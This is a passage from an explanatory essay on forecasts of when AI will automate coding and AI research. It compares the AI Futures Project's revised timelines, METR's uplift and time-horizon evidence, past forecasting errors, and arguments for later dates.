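Most of these methods use Anthropic's test scores, staff surveys or ratings of its own research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods. Davidson's model also assumes that better software can sustain an explosion without more chips. Economists who study the feedback loop dispute this assumption.

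The easiest method to follow is extrapolating uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coders. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used it in August to forecast when an automated coder would arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, assumed that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 4, the disputed figure from a survey of Anthropic's staff, would move the forecast eight months earlier, to September 2027.

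The full model gives the earliest date. It simulates many possible futures with different assumptions about how AI research works. The researchers kept only the futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. When they also required a factor of just 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the remaining futures had slower growth.

Such futures were rare in the model. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version, the group's most aggressive, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. Either something unlikely happened, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate is too high. Discarding all the other futures leaves out the possibility that the estimate is too high.

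Suppose the chance of such a speedup was 4% before METR's study, and that METR had an 80% chance of reporting about what it did if the speedup were real and a 10% chance if it were not. The chance that the speedup is real would then be 25%. It would be much higher for someone who already thought 4% was too low, as Mowshowitz did. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months, and that people who changed their forecasts sharply in November should have done so earlier.

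Taking into account more than the model, all the researchers in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They note that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they doubt that any would change the main conclusions. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the same post calls for one, so it describes what they think is possible rather than inevitable.

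### Forecasts that moved both ways

The group's forecasts had already moved several times. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model. At the time, Kokotajlo said progress seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and gave his new estimate as "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. One of the main reasons for the model's later date was that the researchers expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding, but the METR report later undermined that reason.

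The table shows when Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland expected an automated coder to be as likely as not.

| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

These medians are very uncertain. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. He had chosen later dates than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes, and he thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. By November, his median for the harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

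The forecasts moved partly because forecasters changed their minds about what a milestone requires. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings his forecast date forward by more than six months.

In August, Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because three methods gave similar dates for the arrival of an automated coder. He had chosen the inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its researchers might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results before choosing.

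Revising a forecast in both directions suggests that the researchers respond to evidence. But forecasts that move by two years in a few months can't be precise to within a year, and the next unexpected result could move them back.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions from the past two years, including his own, with the results. Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which has long argued that AGI could arrive soon.

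| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
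| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (AI Impacts survey) | Possibly September 2026, awaiting validation |
| Effects on employment and economic output by late 2026 | Small (most forecasters) | Small |

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics, where a program or an answer key can often check the work. Forecasts of effects on the wider economy were about right. This pattern fits the view that AI improves fastest where checking is easy, so the errors are weaker evidence about work that nobody can check automatically. Revenue is an exception to this pattern, because customers pay for AI in all kinds of work.

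Company leaders tend to err in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions, five of which have been settled. It counts only one of the five as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It counts as wrong the predictions by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are weak evidence about forecasting in general, and some of the failed ones may be wrong only about timing. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, which is close to Amodei's 90%, though only at his own company. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that whatever leaders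 promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

The forecasts in *AI 2027* have been fairly accurate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% as fast as forecast. They later raised the figure to about 75%, and by August the range was 70% to 90%. That month, the uplift AI gives to software research lagged well behind most of the other measures, but by November AI-driven acceleration, which depends on that uplift, was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of that reversal must come from new information about the past, since METR's data go back to well before August, so the uplift is evidently hard to estimate.

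A forecast that does well for 18 months may still go wrong over ten years. The early results mainly test whether recent trends continue, not whether AI research will speed itself up or how quickly the gains will spread from coding to other work.

### The case for later dates

The experts whose median forecast was 2050 were predicting a system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the occupation that is hardest for AI. AI could do most office work and most AI research years before it met this definition. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 and AGI only in 2050 if AI's progress in research carries over slowly to work such as negotiation or medical diagnosis.

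The same experts also expected slow progress on tasks that are easy to check. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, while superforecasters gave 2028. Extending the trend from Mythos Preview gives October 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months and February 2027 if it doubles every seven. The experts have underestimated the speed of progress before and expect a sharp slowdown soon, so they may also be underestimating progress by 2050. But their doubts about the hardest occupations don't depend on METR's trend.

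**Success at real work.** Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers more direct evidence for later dates. Using companies' records of their own employees' requests, he puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the horizon would reach a working month in November 2029 if it doubled every four months, or in March 2032 if it doubled every seven. Naam also finds that the horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend between June and October, which would push those dates later.

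Naam says extrapolated benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI. That would make them almost nine hours long, but the longest 80% horizon METR has measured is 3.1 hours, about 12 times the OpenAI figure. Converting index scores into horizons has misled forecasters before. In the spring, Todd expected Mythos Preview to have an 80% horizon of about six hours, nearly twice what METR measured.

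Part of the remaining difference comes from the people used for comparison. METR times skilled programmers who may not know the field, and an expert could do the same task up to ten times as fast. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes may therefore take METR's programmers much longer. In the spring, Greenblatt estimated that horizons on companies' internal tasks were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and he did not see the gap growing rapidly. Naam has newer and more detailed data, but the size of the gap remains uncertain.

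Greenblatt has short timelines, but he provides some of the best evidence that AI will lag on work that is hard to check. He estimates that AI's 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas is about 20 times as long as its horizon on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be four times as long.

Greenblatt thinks that being able to check a task easily has two advantages. Developers can use the check to train the model, and the agent can use it while working, by writing tests, finding its mistakes and trying again. He thinks the second advantage matters more. He sees a gap between tasks that agents can check themselves and tasks that only their trainers can check, and a smaller gap between tasks that only trainers can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

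Most AI research falls outside the easy category. Comparing ways to train a model may need expensive experiments, and choosing which experiments to run needs judgement. Greenblatt finds that judgement improves much more slowly than agents' general abilities. This is perhaps because judgement depends more on pretraining, which he thinks advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If horizons on such work started at 3.1 hours and doubled every eight to twelve months instead of every four, they would reach a working month between March 2030 and February 2032. The real dates could be later, since agents probably start with shorter horizons on such work.

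Salvaggio doubts that recursive self-improvement can continue in a closed loop. Agents running on one model share the same training, so adding more of them does not add much variety. If they also choose the tasks and judge the results, he expects them to converge on the same ideas. In his view, something outside the loop has to provide a better signal or change the one the loop uses.

He points to the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which handled the engineering but didn't respond well to feedback or recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again.

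This criticism applies less to current research, in which people choose the direction and AI carries out much of the work. METR's findings at Anthropic concern that kind of assisted research. But the criticism applies directly to the superhuman AI researcher, because that milestone requires AI to work without human researchers. Experiments would still give an automated laboratory signals from outside the model, but it is harder to learn from a test which experiments are worth running and when to give up on an idea.

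Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's speedup. AI's contribution could therefore be smaller than METR's rough estimate of 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but other kinds of spending may also have contributed. If AI's share is small, the case for a superhuman researcher in 2027 is much weaker.

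Mowshowitz accepts most of the AI Futures Project's argument but expects a short delay. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slowed progress, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a real possibility. Measurements of past progress are noisy, and small errors in the estimated rate of acceleration lead to large errors in the forecast date.

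### Why the forecasts differ so much

The AI Futures Project's figures illustrate that last point. In the slower version of its model, AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.2 in May 2026 and by 1.7 in November. The increase over the pace without AI therefore grows from 20% to 70%, or 3.5-fold in six months. If it kept growing at that rate for another year, progress in November 2027 would be almost ten times as fast as without AI. But if the multiplier in May was really 1.4, the increase would have grown only 1.75-fold, and progress in November 2027 would be about three times as fast. Nobody can measure the effect precisely enough to tell these cases apart. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to multiply the pace of progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

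Neither calculation shows whether the gain will keep compounding or level off as easy improvements run out and computing power and review time become scarce.

Forecasters also disagree about whether improvement in AI research will carry over to other work. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project expect that a superhuman AI researcher would soon build AI that beats experts at nearly everything. To do so, it would have to find better ways to train models for work that cannot be checked automatically, such as deciding whether a business plan is sound. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 already matches expert researchers in research taste, which would support early dates. However, the comparison used tasks whose answers the testers could check, so it does not show whether improvement in AI research will carry over to other work.

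The required success rate also matters. AI research can tolerate many failures if experiments reveal which ideas work. A company can try a hundred changes to its training code and keep the three that make it faster. In accounting or medicine, somebody has to find each error before it does harm, so a system that is right 80% of the time may save little work. AI could therefore automate much of its own development before people can trust it with accounting.

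Greenblatt expects that at the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon more like hours or days.
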